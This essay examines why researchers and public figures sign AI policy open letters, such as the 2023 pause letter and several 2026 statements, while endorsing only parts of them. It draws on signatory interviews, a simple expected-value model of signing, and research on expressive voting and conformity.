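# Why people sign open letters they only partly endorse: motives and signalling in AI policy petitions

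## Open letters, petitions and the main AI statements since 2023

An open letter is a text published with the names of people who want to be seen supporting it. Since 2023, researchers, executives, economists and campaigners have repeatedly used open letters to call for policies on artificial intelligence, and many signatories agree with only part of what they signed. For example, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. When Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories for their reasons a few weeks later, for *Why They're Worried*, Vardi told them that he "disagreed with almost every line".

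Partial endorsement means signing a text while doubting or rejecting some of its claims or demands. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, openly acknowledged it. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent", the institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), nine days after the date on the letter, and added that this was fine. That does not explain why anyone would sign a text they mostly reject, or what a reader can learn from such a signature. Part of the explanation is the open letter format itself.

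### Open letters and petitions

A petition is a signed request for a specific action, often addressed to a parliament or government under rules that set who may sign and how officials must respond. In the United Kingdom, for example, only British citizens and UK residents may sign a petition on Parliament's website. A petition there gets a written government response at 10,000 signatures and is considered for debate at 100,000.

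The organisers of an open letter write the text, choose the addressee, decide who may sign and how to check the names, and close the list when they like. No number of signatures obliges anyone to respond, so a few famous or well-placed signatories can matter more than another ten thousand unknown ones.

People often confuse "petition" and "letter". When the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed a statement by AI company employees in August 2026, his press release, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), used "petition" in the headline and "letter" in the text. "Letter" is the better word, since no formal procedure followed from the signatures.

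The same text can also circulate as both an open letter and a petition. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* began as an open letter. The campaign group Ekō then ran it as a petition, and the institute added 5,000 of Ekō's signatures to its own total. Signatories cannot control how others describe what they signed. Someone else started a separate Change.org petition, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which invokes the standing of the original signatories and calls on the United Nations, among others, to act. It describes their statement as a call for "an immediate global ban", but the statement called for a prohibition that could end once two conditions were met.

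### The parts of a letter

Most open letters consist of claims about the world, a demand, an addressee and a list of signatories. The pause letter is long enough that a reader can easily agree with one part and not the next.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" claims, among other things, that AI laboratories are caught in an "out-of-control race" and that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. It calls on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, in a public and verifiable way. If the laboratories cannot arrange a pause quickly, it wants governments to impose a moratorium. It also asks for shared safety protocols under outside audit, new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking of synthetic content, legal liability for harm, and public funding for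 safety research. The letter addresses its requests first to the laboratories, then to governments, and finally to developers and policymakers together.

One person might think that the AI race is dangerous but that a six-month pause would be useless. Another might want regulators and liability law, and regard the letter's passage about nonhuman minds that could "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" as science fiction. Both can sign, and readers can't tell from the list of signatories that their views differ.

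Most signatories could not have changed the letter's wording. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few AI experts, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. Everyone else learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign the finished text. Struckman and Kupiec report that the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, and they describe even these people as "unconsulted".

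*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement that Gottheimer supported, gave signatories slightly more room by letting them attach personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government gets involved, a wish that is not in the statement. When the list had 1,171 names, it had 76 comments, so more than nine in ten signatories had left only their names.

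### Six statements, 2023 to 2026

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement names no addressee and calls for no particular action. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) could therefore list the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, even though the pause letter would have interrupted their companies' AI development. Nobody in Meta's leadership had signed.

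In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this one on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and strong public support for going ahead. The institute sought a broad range of signatories this time. It quoted Prince Harry in its press release, and in its newsletter it asked who would have predicted Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, "signing the same open letter".

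Three more statements came out within about two weeks in July 2026. Four economists organised the first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy on a larger scale than the Industrial Revolution and far faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the effects and start building policies and institutions to handle them. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted supporters from the left, such as Paul Krugman, and from the right, such as Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen.

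The next two letters came from inside the AI industry. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. The coalition behind it, led by Nvidia and Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), wants American policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared training data and tools, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and leave room for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to head off limits that the US government might impose in the name of safety.

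*Pacing the Frontier* followed four days later. Its signatories work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems at a given time. They believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They do not ask for the slowdown now. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, adds that two AI-policy non-profits supported the organisers.

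The open-weights letter is the only one signed solely by organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Senior people at all three companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as individuals. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about who may download and adapt models and the other is about how fast the most advanced models develop. Scott makes much the same point. But Google's signature shows what the company decided to support, and very little about how many people at Google agree.

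| Text | Date | Organiser | Demand | Signatories | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter) | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Researchers, executives, the general public | 31,810, after 24 March 2026 |
| *Statement on AI Risk* | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | AI scientists, company heads, other public figures | More than 350, probably near launch |
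| *Statement on Superintelligence* | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Scientists, faith leaders, politicians, artists, the general public | 134,015, after 24 March 2026 |
| *We Must Act Now* | 13 July 2026 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek, Tom Cunningham | Study AI's economic effects and begin building policies and institutions for them | Economists, AI researchers, technologists, former officials | Nearly 2,000 on 15 July 2026 |
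| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | 24 July 2026 | Coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft | Promote open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions on them | Companies and other organisations | More than 270 by 3 August 2026; list closed |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies, with two non-profits | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 on 2 August 2026 |

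Signature counts need care, especially for the pause letter. Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March 2023 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024) put the total at "more than 30,000" in *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute, and the institute's counter has since shown 31,810. The institute organised the letter and holds the list, so its figure is the one to use. The larger number may include submitted signatures that the institute never approved, but neither source explains the gap.

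The pause letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute now says it verifies signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has its own staff review them. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. It publishes their names without a total. The figure of more than 350 comes from an undated web notice, also titled *Statement on AI Risk*, and probably describes the list around the time of its launch.

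Totals also keep changing while a list stays open. The superintelligence statement had over 15,000 signatures on its first day, and later 71,390, then 134,015. (One of the institute's own pages dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before the public launch.) The open-weights letter grew from 25 organisations to more than 270 in ten days, after which Microsoft stopped adding names. The totals also cover different groups, since anyone with an email address can sign the superintelligence statement, whereas the 1,324 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* all had to work at one of a small number of companies.

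### Three things a letter might achieve

A year after the pause letter, Aguirre conceded that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up", but he also wrote that the letter had made headlines around the world. Drawing attention to an issue is a separate achievement from winning a demand. Researchers call it agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues the public and officials attend to, as distinct from what they decide. Some supporters never expected the six-month pause itself to achieve much more than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, thought the pause was important "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the groundwork it might lay.

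A letter can also let people know who holds which view. A signature is a signal, a visible act from which others infer the signer's belief. Suppose that many engineers at an AI company privately think their field is moving too fast, but each assumes that the others disagree. An engineer who speaks up risks looking foolish or disloyal, so nobody does. A public list of signatures corrects the mistake for everyone at once, rather than one private conversation at a time, and each engineer knows that the others have seen the same names. Their agreement becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, which makes the subject much safer to raise.

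The Center for AI Safety says that one purpose of its one-sentence statement is to create common knowledge, and that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The Future of Life Institute states the same aim for its text on superintelligence, and Schulman gave it as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The aim was already present in 2023, when a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi Mowshowitz's post, who had seen the pause letter in preparation, hoped it would establish that a lot of people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4.

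In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, but he points out that even readers who reject it learn from the list of signatories that many employees of the major laboratories expect automated research to speed up soon and are frightened by the prospect.

A person who thinks a demand is mistaken or hopeless can still have an instrumental motive for signing, meaning a wish to bring about a result, if the result they want is public attention or a visible show of concern. Others sign from an expressive motive, to state a view or show an allegiance whatever the result. Vardi's signature looks more instrumental than expressive, since he valued having a first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

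The three achievements can also conflict. People who sign mainly for the attention a letter attracts lengthen the list and increase news coverage, but they also make it harder to tell how many signatories want what the letter asks for. Vardi, for example, signed the letter calling for a six-month pause and shared its worry, but did not endorse most of its text.

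## What signatories of the 2023 pause letter said about their reasons

Moshe Vardi was one of 37 early signatories who told Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), why they had signed the pause letter. The students had noticed that the press covered a few famous signatories, such as Elon Musk, and almost ignored the hundreds of researchers whose names had made the letter credible. They wanted to know whether those researchers agreed with the letter as much as people assumed, and found that they mostly did not.

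### Who answered

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for an MIT course. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find publicly, and then nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because they expected email from an MIT address to get through. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 people, asking each for half an hour, and the others answered in writing. Nearly all the answers came between 20 April and 8 May 2023, roughly three to six weeks after the letter became public.

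People who had no time for an interview could fill in one of two questionnaires, with 20 questions or 11. Both asked respondents to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), how far they agreed that the letter reflected their own thoughts, that signatories were largely unified in their view of AI, that a moratorium was necessary and that one would happen. The authors chart the ratings in an appendix but draw their conclusions from what people said and wrote. The rating on whether a moratorium would happen is limited evidence of why people signed, because it measures what they expected in late April, when no laboratory had paused, and they may have expected something else when they signed.

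Struckman and Kupiec call their sample "exceptionally small". It covered five continents and included company heads and law professors, but most of the people they name are academics. The participants were also among the first to sign, when the Future of Life Institute was approaching researchers personally. People who read about the letter in a newspaper and signed on the website may have had quite different reasons.

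The students questioned only people who had signed, apart from one retired Microsoft executive who described his own career. They therefore could not compare signatories with people who had the same worries but did not sign, such as Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine. Singh told Shani Murray, who wrote about the letter for the university, that he agreed with two colleagues who had signed, but that the letter did not focus enough on concrete dangers and workable plans. Several of the 37 had similar complaints and signed anyway. Their answers show what they hoped to gain by signing, but not why that was enough for them and not for Singh.

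### Wanting a pause and expecting one

Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope, when they signed, that the laboratories would pause for six months. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who runs a British research firm, said he had neither expected nor hoped for a six-month pause and did not believe any other signatory had expected one. None of the people the students spoke to was confident that a pause was realistic.

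Many interviewees wanted a pause even though they doubted that anyone would agree to one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everyone breathe. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, said that slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. An anonymous respondent struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month break would not have improved how people adopted a technology.

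Others objected to the demand itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, thought that "the request was not the right one" and that the letter's reasons were also wrong. Another, anonymous signatory had not read the whole text and did not "buy into it all".

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, gave the answer that the authors take as the consensus. He said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, but that he had weighed the good against the bad and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

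Struckman and Kupiec report these views with words like "many", "few" and "more than a few" and give no counts, so it is impossible to say how many of the 37 wanted a pause but did not expect one, and how many thought a pause was the wrong idea. They also began by expecting disagreement. They write in their introduction that "of course" the signatories did not agree with every line, and this expectation may have made them quicker to quote disagreement. Still, some of the answers are hard to explain as an attempt to look good, since signatories had little to gain by telling two students that they signed the letter without finishing it.

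### What they hoped a signature would do

Everyone who took part thought AI companies were moving too fast. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT and once spent a year at OpenAI, could see why engineers prefer speed, since moving fast is often the quickest way to solve a problem and the consequences are hard to predict. Rosman thought the habit had become dangerous. Software developers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. With AI, he said, there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right", and revising afterwards doesn't help if the first serious error is permanent.

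Some signatories hoped to make it easier for the companies to slow down. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that each company was afraid of losing a winner-take-all competition and did not trust the others to stop if it stopped. He did not think they wanted to destroy the world. A letter cannot create that trust, but it can give a cautious manager a reason to offer when colleagues ask why a release is late. Reiner said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed that they had slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise.

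Perilli had no such faith in the companies. He said the people building these systems see a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task as well as people can. He did not think they would "let a group of researchers or AI ethicists get in the way". He signed because he thought the letter was the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

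Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, mainly wanted to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will", he told the students. Alessandro Saffiotti, who heads a robotics laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, also wanted to make politicians aware of the dangers of uncontrolled development. Signatories disagreed about how much governments could do. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, said that governments understand technology mainly as a source of tax revenue, and that technology companies outsmart them even on tax. Isola was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving. He said it would "probably mess it up", but that this was better than ignoring the problem.

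Every signatory interviewed said they signed partly in the hope of improving how the public understood AI. Chuck Anderson, who works on neural networks at Colorado State University, had worried for years that poorly reviewed publications and the popular press were misrepresenting what AI could do. Joe Kwon, who researches how models behave in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". James Koppel, who trains professional programmers, said he would do a great deal to persuade a single person to take the risks more seriously.

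Baeza-Yates rejected both the letter's request and its reasons, but signed because he thought that, "given the main signatories", it could have a public impact. The other names mattered more to him than the text. Nearly all of these motives are instrumental, but the result people wanted was usually attention, which they could get whether or not any laboratory paused.

### Different worries behind the same signature

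The signatories disagreed even more about what was wrong. The students report that a large majority of interviewees did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Vardi told them, "Doomsday is not upon us", and wanted to deal with existing dangers. Most interviewees mentioned job losses, but very few mentioned the environment.

| Signatory | Main worries | Preferred remedy |
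|---|---|---|
| James Koppel | Human extinction | Do not build anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Moshe Vardi | Political and economic polarisation, more convincing phishing emails, loss of white-collar jobs | Possibly controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons |
| Benjamin Rosman | Fraud with cloned voices, dangerous chemicals, mass unemployment | Oversight committees, and no open public access to the largest models |
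| Alessandro Perilli | Job losses, a few developers deciding how AI answers people everywhere | Outside scrutiny of training data and methods |
| Alan Winfield | Careless engineering, mistreatment of content moderators, energy use | Regulation of the kind that aviation has |
| Phillip Isola | Military use | Ideally, development in research settings only |
| Andrew Barto | Political propaganda, systems that optimise for the wrong goal | Strong rules for industry that leave research free |

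Koppel and Perilli both signed the letter, but their views are the furthest apart. Koppel argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should pursue it, and he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Perilli told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing", and he warned against rules that would make it too troublesome to sell an AI model. Taken literally, the letter's main demand was more than he wanted.

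Signatories who worried about AI's effect on work often had different concerns. Rosman feared that unemployment would leave many people with no stake in their society, and that violence might follow. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, felt "vaguely threatened" because he writes and does mathematics. Perilli, who had helped run one of the world's largest projects for automating computer systems, had never before felt that technology put jobs at serious risk.

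Signatories' worries about power varied in the same way. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Winfield was angry that companies were making vast amounts of money from publicly funded science.

Every respondent was hopeful about some use of AI, such as drug discovery or wider access to education, but none thought it should be left entirely to the free market. Many were troubled that developers could not explain how their own models reached an answer. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for good results, said this matters because the system finds the best way to reach the goal its designer specifies, but nobody knows in advance what that way will be. He added that the goal may not be what the designer really wanted.

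### Signatories who explained themselves in public

Some well-known signatories published their reasons themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is an unusual case because the institute had consulted him on the text. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a blog post from April 2023, he said that he had signed to alert the public to the need to slow down. He said he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but AI development had accelerated unexpectedly, and he feared that commercial competition after ChatGPT would push companies to give up their habits of openness.

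Bengio worried mainly about democracy. He argued that machines that can pass for people are useful for political manipulation, and that ever more powerful tools could concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He distanced himself somewhat from long-termism, which gives great weight to the far future, and said that harm to people alive today was more tangible. When asked why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed, he replied that by signing "one does not become bound by all the other statements of the signatories".

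He did take the pause seriously. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, he told reporters at a press conference that governments and other oversight bodies needed the six months to understand, audit and verify AI systems. In his blog post he called the hope of persuading the tech giants "slim", but thought a society-wide discussion was worth starting anyway. He compared the letter to efforts against climate change, which people continue even though they don't seem to be working.

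Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, published his reservations in *A temporary pause on training extra* on the day the letter came out. He wrote that he had not helped draft the letter, and asked how anyone would know whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had not published the details of GPT-4. But he supported the spirit of the letter, which he took to be a call for developers to proceed with caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

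NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that Marcus was worried about widely deployed "mediocre AI" that criminals or terrorists could use to trick people, not about an imminent superintelligence. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he said he signed because of misinformation, and he feared that digital manipulation would turn the 2024 American election into a "train wreck".

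Marcus's later post *I am not afraid of robots* gives the most detailed account of how someone comes to sign a letter that they would have written differently. He explained that a month before the pause letter, he had co-written a proposal with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. It called for a temporary ban on deploying AI widely, but not on research, until governments had an approval system like the one for medicines. By the time he saw the institute's letter, the text was final and about thirty significant people had signed. He could have criticised it or promoted his own plan, but he thought building a coalition was more important. He saw that Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had joined, and he liked the chance to work with people he often disagreed with, including Musk.

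Marcus says he "held [his] nose" over the letter's suggestion that AGI was close and over its vague GPT-4 threshold. He did not think the moratorium had a realistic chance. His "real reason" for signing was that he thought it was time for people to speak up together.

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was less enthusiastic. In a tweet quoted by Vice, he wrote, "I don't think a six month pause is the best idea". He did not agree with everything in the letter either, but found "some interesting things" in it. *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023) reported his comments to the BBC that May. He said that a more capable AI would probably just find humans boring, but that he could be wrong and the question deserved public discussion.

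Mostaque also had a business interest. Stability AI was releasing new products and trying to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion, and he promoted it as more open than OpenAI. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have delayed OpenAI but probably not affected Stability's image generators. His comments do not show that this influenced him. But people seldom volunteer such a motive, so asking signatories for their reasons is a poor way to find out whether it played a part.

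At a technology conference in Paris in June 2023, Musk said he had not expected any company to go along with the letter, but wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Of all these explanations, his comes closest to a purely expressive motive, since he wanted people to know his opinion whatever came of it. Mostaque, by contrast, did not say that he was in favour of a pause.

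Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter did not go far enough. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of early reactions, Soares signed because the letter was a step in the right direction, but he preferred the much stricter measures that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for in *Time* magazine. Other signatories had no evident reservations. In a discussion under *FLI open letter* (2023), a forum post that reproduced the text, Geoffrey Miller wrote that he had signed the letter and strongly supported it.

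### The institute's reply

Signatories began hedging within days of the letter's publication, and the Future of Life Institute addressed this in its FAQ on 31 March. It conceded that not all signatories agreed with the letter, but argued that full consensus was impossible on such difficult issues while AI was advancing so quickly. It said it was glad that many leading AI scientists had signed "despite some disagreement". It also warned that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

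Another answer addressed people who thought AGI was hype. The institute wrote that this view was OK too, because AI systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them, and criminals could already misuse them. It also listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and harm to workers among its concerns. Someone with either Marcus's or Koppel's worries could therefore sign in good conscience.

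The reply is a reasonable defence of the signatories but a less satisfactory one of the list, because the same page cites more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors who had signed. Readers will naturally take those figures as a measure of support for a pause, but some of the professors Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not support one.

### Whether hindsight changed the reasons

Signatories who know that no pause followed have a reason to say they never expected one, because it makes them look realistic and lets them present a failed demand as a successful publicity campaign. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees could have revised their accounts of their motives in this way. The best check is what signatories said before the outcome was clear.

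Some signatories certainly had doubts early on. Mostaque's tweet and Marcus's first post both appeared within days of the letter. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine who signed on the first day, told Murray before the middle of April that he doubted anyone could implement a real pause worldwide, but thought the letter would be useful for raising awareness anyway. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who was outside the campaign, had the same impression and said in March that the people behind the letter had probably "intended it" as a conversation starter.

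Other statements look more like hindsight. On 31 March, the institute wrote that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, telling Semafor that September, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

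The two statements are compatible, since people can hope for something they do not expect. The institute had also written in March that the letter could help build political will for regulation. At that time, though, it emphasized the pause itself, whereas by September it presented the pause as a way to start a conversation.

Marcus's account changed in a similar way. In his post on the first day, he objected to the letter's details and supported its spirit, but did not predict whether the laboratories would comply. He expressed disbelief in the moratorium only in the later post. He may well have been sceptical from the start, since he was already asking how anyone would apply the GPT-4 threshold, but his later statement is the only direct evidence.

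Signatories may also be wrong about what the others thought. In AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, said that the signatories had offered the six-month figure only "for concreteness", to start a discussion, and that a pause of that length would not have been enough anyway. That may describe his own thinking, but it fits the text less well, because the letter has a government moratorium as its fallback, and people who want only a discussion have little need for one.

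Perilli's belief that no signatory expected a pause has the same weakness. He knew what he himself expected, and the students' other interviews suggest that he was right about most of the people they reached. But neither he nor the students could know what the tens of thousands of other signatories expected.

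## How people decide to sign a text they cannot change

Most people who sign an open letter cannot change its wording, so they have to judge the text as a whole, along with what their signature might lead to. A simple model of this choice explains how someone can reasonably sign a letter whose main demand they oppose. It also suggests that when the list of signatories is long, influencing policy is only a small part of why most of them sign.

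### What a signature is worth

A letter might affect several outcomes, such as a pause in AI training, new regulation or press coverage. For each one, take the amount by which a single signature changes its probability, multiply that by how good or bad the signatory thinks the outcome would be, and add up the results. Then add the satisfaction of having stated a view and any goodwill from colleagues, and subtract the harm that signing may do to the person's reputation. In symbols:

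V = Σ (Δpᵢ × wᵢ) + E + S − R

Δpᵢ is the change in the probability of outcome i, and wᵢ is what that outcome is worth to the signatory. E is the expressive benefit, S the social benefit and R the reputational cost. The person has reason to sign if V is above zero. The sum at the front covers instrumental motives, and E covers expressive ones.

Hardly anyone does this arithmetic before signing, but the formula is useful because it separates how much someone wants an outcome from how likely they think the letter is to achieve it.

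The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher thinks a six-month pause would do harm and rates it at −10. She wants regulators to pay more attention to AI and rates that at +20. She believes the letter as a whole raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point and the chance of more regulatory attention by 20 percentage points.

| Outcome | Worth to the researcher | Change in probability | Value |
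|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | −10 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| Regulatory attention | +20 | 0.20 | +4.0 |
| Whole letter | | | +3.9 |

She therefore has good reason to hope the letter does well, although she opposes its demand. Endorsing the demand does her little harm because she does not expect anyone to meet it. Even if she rated a pause at −100, the letter would still be worth 3 to her. At her original rating, the letter would have to raise the chance of a pause by 40 percentage points before the harm cancelled the benefit.

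She is relying on officials to ignore the demand for a pause, and they may not. If the laboratories do pause, she will have helped cause something she thinks is harmful, and nobody reading the list will know that she objected. Other signatories may also be relying on officials to ignore the demand, but a thousand signatures together give officials a reason to take it seriously.

The value of 3.9 is for the whole letter. If 1,000 people sign and each name matters equally, each signature contributes 0.0039. A famous signatory who accounts for 5% of the letter's effect contributes 0.195, or fifty times as much.

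Some names matter more than others, and an extra name may matter less as the list grows. Prominent signatories also attract others. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, for example, signed the pause letter because of the main signatories, so part of his signature's influence is due to them. Organisers have long known this. Time's *The Petition Game*, an essay from Lyndon Johnson's presidency, quotes a critic of scientists' petitions who complained that organisers "choose people who sound impressive to the public".

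For an ordinary signatory, even weak feelings can outweigh the 0.0039 that her influence is worth. Suppose the researcher gains 0.05 from saying what she thinks and pleasing a colleague. This is a quarter of one percent of what regulatory attention is worth to her, but about thirteen times the value of her influence. A reputational loss of 0.06 would then stop her from signing. With the same gain and loss, the famous signatory would still have a net benefit of 0.185 and sign, although famous people usually have more reputation to lose.

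Influence can matter more to signatories who consider what an outcome is worth to everyone. The ratings so far measure only what it is worth to one person. James Koppel, who feared human extinction, would have put the stakes above 20. If the researcher rates regulatory attention at 20,000 because it would benefit millions of people, her signature is worth about 4, which easily outweighs a colleague's goodwill. Defenders of voting similarly argue that a tiny chance of deciding an election is worth having if the result matters to a whole country.

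The objection works only if her signature raises the probability by its share, which in this example is 0.02 of a percentage point. Unlike an election, an open letter has no point at which one more name decides the outcome, and it is quite possible that the thousandth name changes nothing. Still, even a signatory far down the list can sincerely sign for instrumental reasons if she believes the stakes are enormous.

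### Expressive choice, in the voting booth and on a public list

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect that people won't bother to sign. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that members of a large group have no incentive to contribute, because no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others. He thought social pressure could solve this problem only in groups small enough for members to meet face to face. *Social information and political participation on the internet* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2011) points to a footnote in which Olson allowed that constant propaganda might create a similar pressure in a large group, though he thought it would cost too much. The internet has since made it cheap to tell many people what others are doing.

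Voting raises the same puzzle, since one vote almost never decides a national election. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argue that a vote is mainly a way of expressing support. Unlike a shopper, who gets the product they pick, a voter gets whichever candidate the other voters choose. They compare voting to cheering at a sports match. Fans enjoy cheering for their side, and most would keep doing it even if they were sure it didn't affect the score.

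If people vote partly to express themselves, they may vote for things they would not choose if the decision were theirs alone. Suppose a new tax would cost a voter £1,000 and their vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the matter. The expected cost of voting for the tax is a tenth of a penny, a very low price for feeling generous. A signatory can be in the same position. Someone who would hesitate to order a pause if they had the power can sign a letter demanding one because they want to stand with the people urging caution.

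The comparison with voting is limited because signatures on an open letter are public. Nobody can check how a voter voted, so voters can express a view at little risk, and their audience is mostly themselves. A signature is lasting evidence that colleagues can admire and employers can object to, so the model needs separate terms for social benefit and reputational harm. Margetts and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Doe v. Reed*, on making the names on referendum petitions public, as something that gives people more to lose by signing.

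Other people can also sway a choice more easily when it is public. The psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton reviewed the early experiments in *Manipulation of Human Behaviour* (1961). In an experiment they ran with Olmstead, other people's answers influenced students significantly more when the students had to give their names than when they could stay anonymous. Two other teams got similar results. Blake and Mouton thought this explained why democracies use the secret ballot. An open letter, by contrast, publishes signers' names alongside the opinion.

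Unlike votes, signatures also don't count equally, so Brennan and Lomasky's argument fits an unknown signatory much better than a Nobel laureate whose name may get the letter into the newspapers. A ballot also offers alternatives, while an open letter records only support, so a person who wants regulation without a pause cannot choose that instead. If they don't sign, they look the same as someone who opposes the whole letter or has never heard of it.

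### Watching someone else sign

In the 1950s, psychologists began to study petitions as an example of conformity. In *Social Forces in Petition-Signing* (1956), Blake, Mouton and Hain described an experiment in which people saw someone else sign a petition or refuse before deciding themselves. The experimenters also varied how strongly they worded the request.

The other person's choice affected both how many people signed and how they responded to the wording. A stronger request got more signatures when the other person had signed, but fewer when the other person had refused. A forceful appeal seems to backfire once someone has shown that it is possible to say no.

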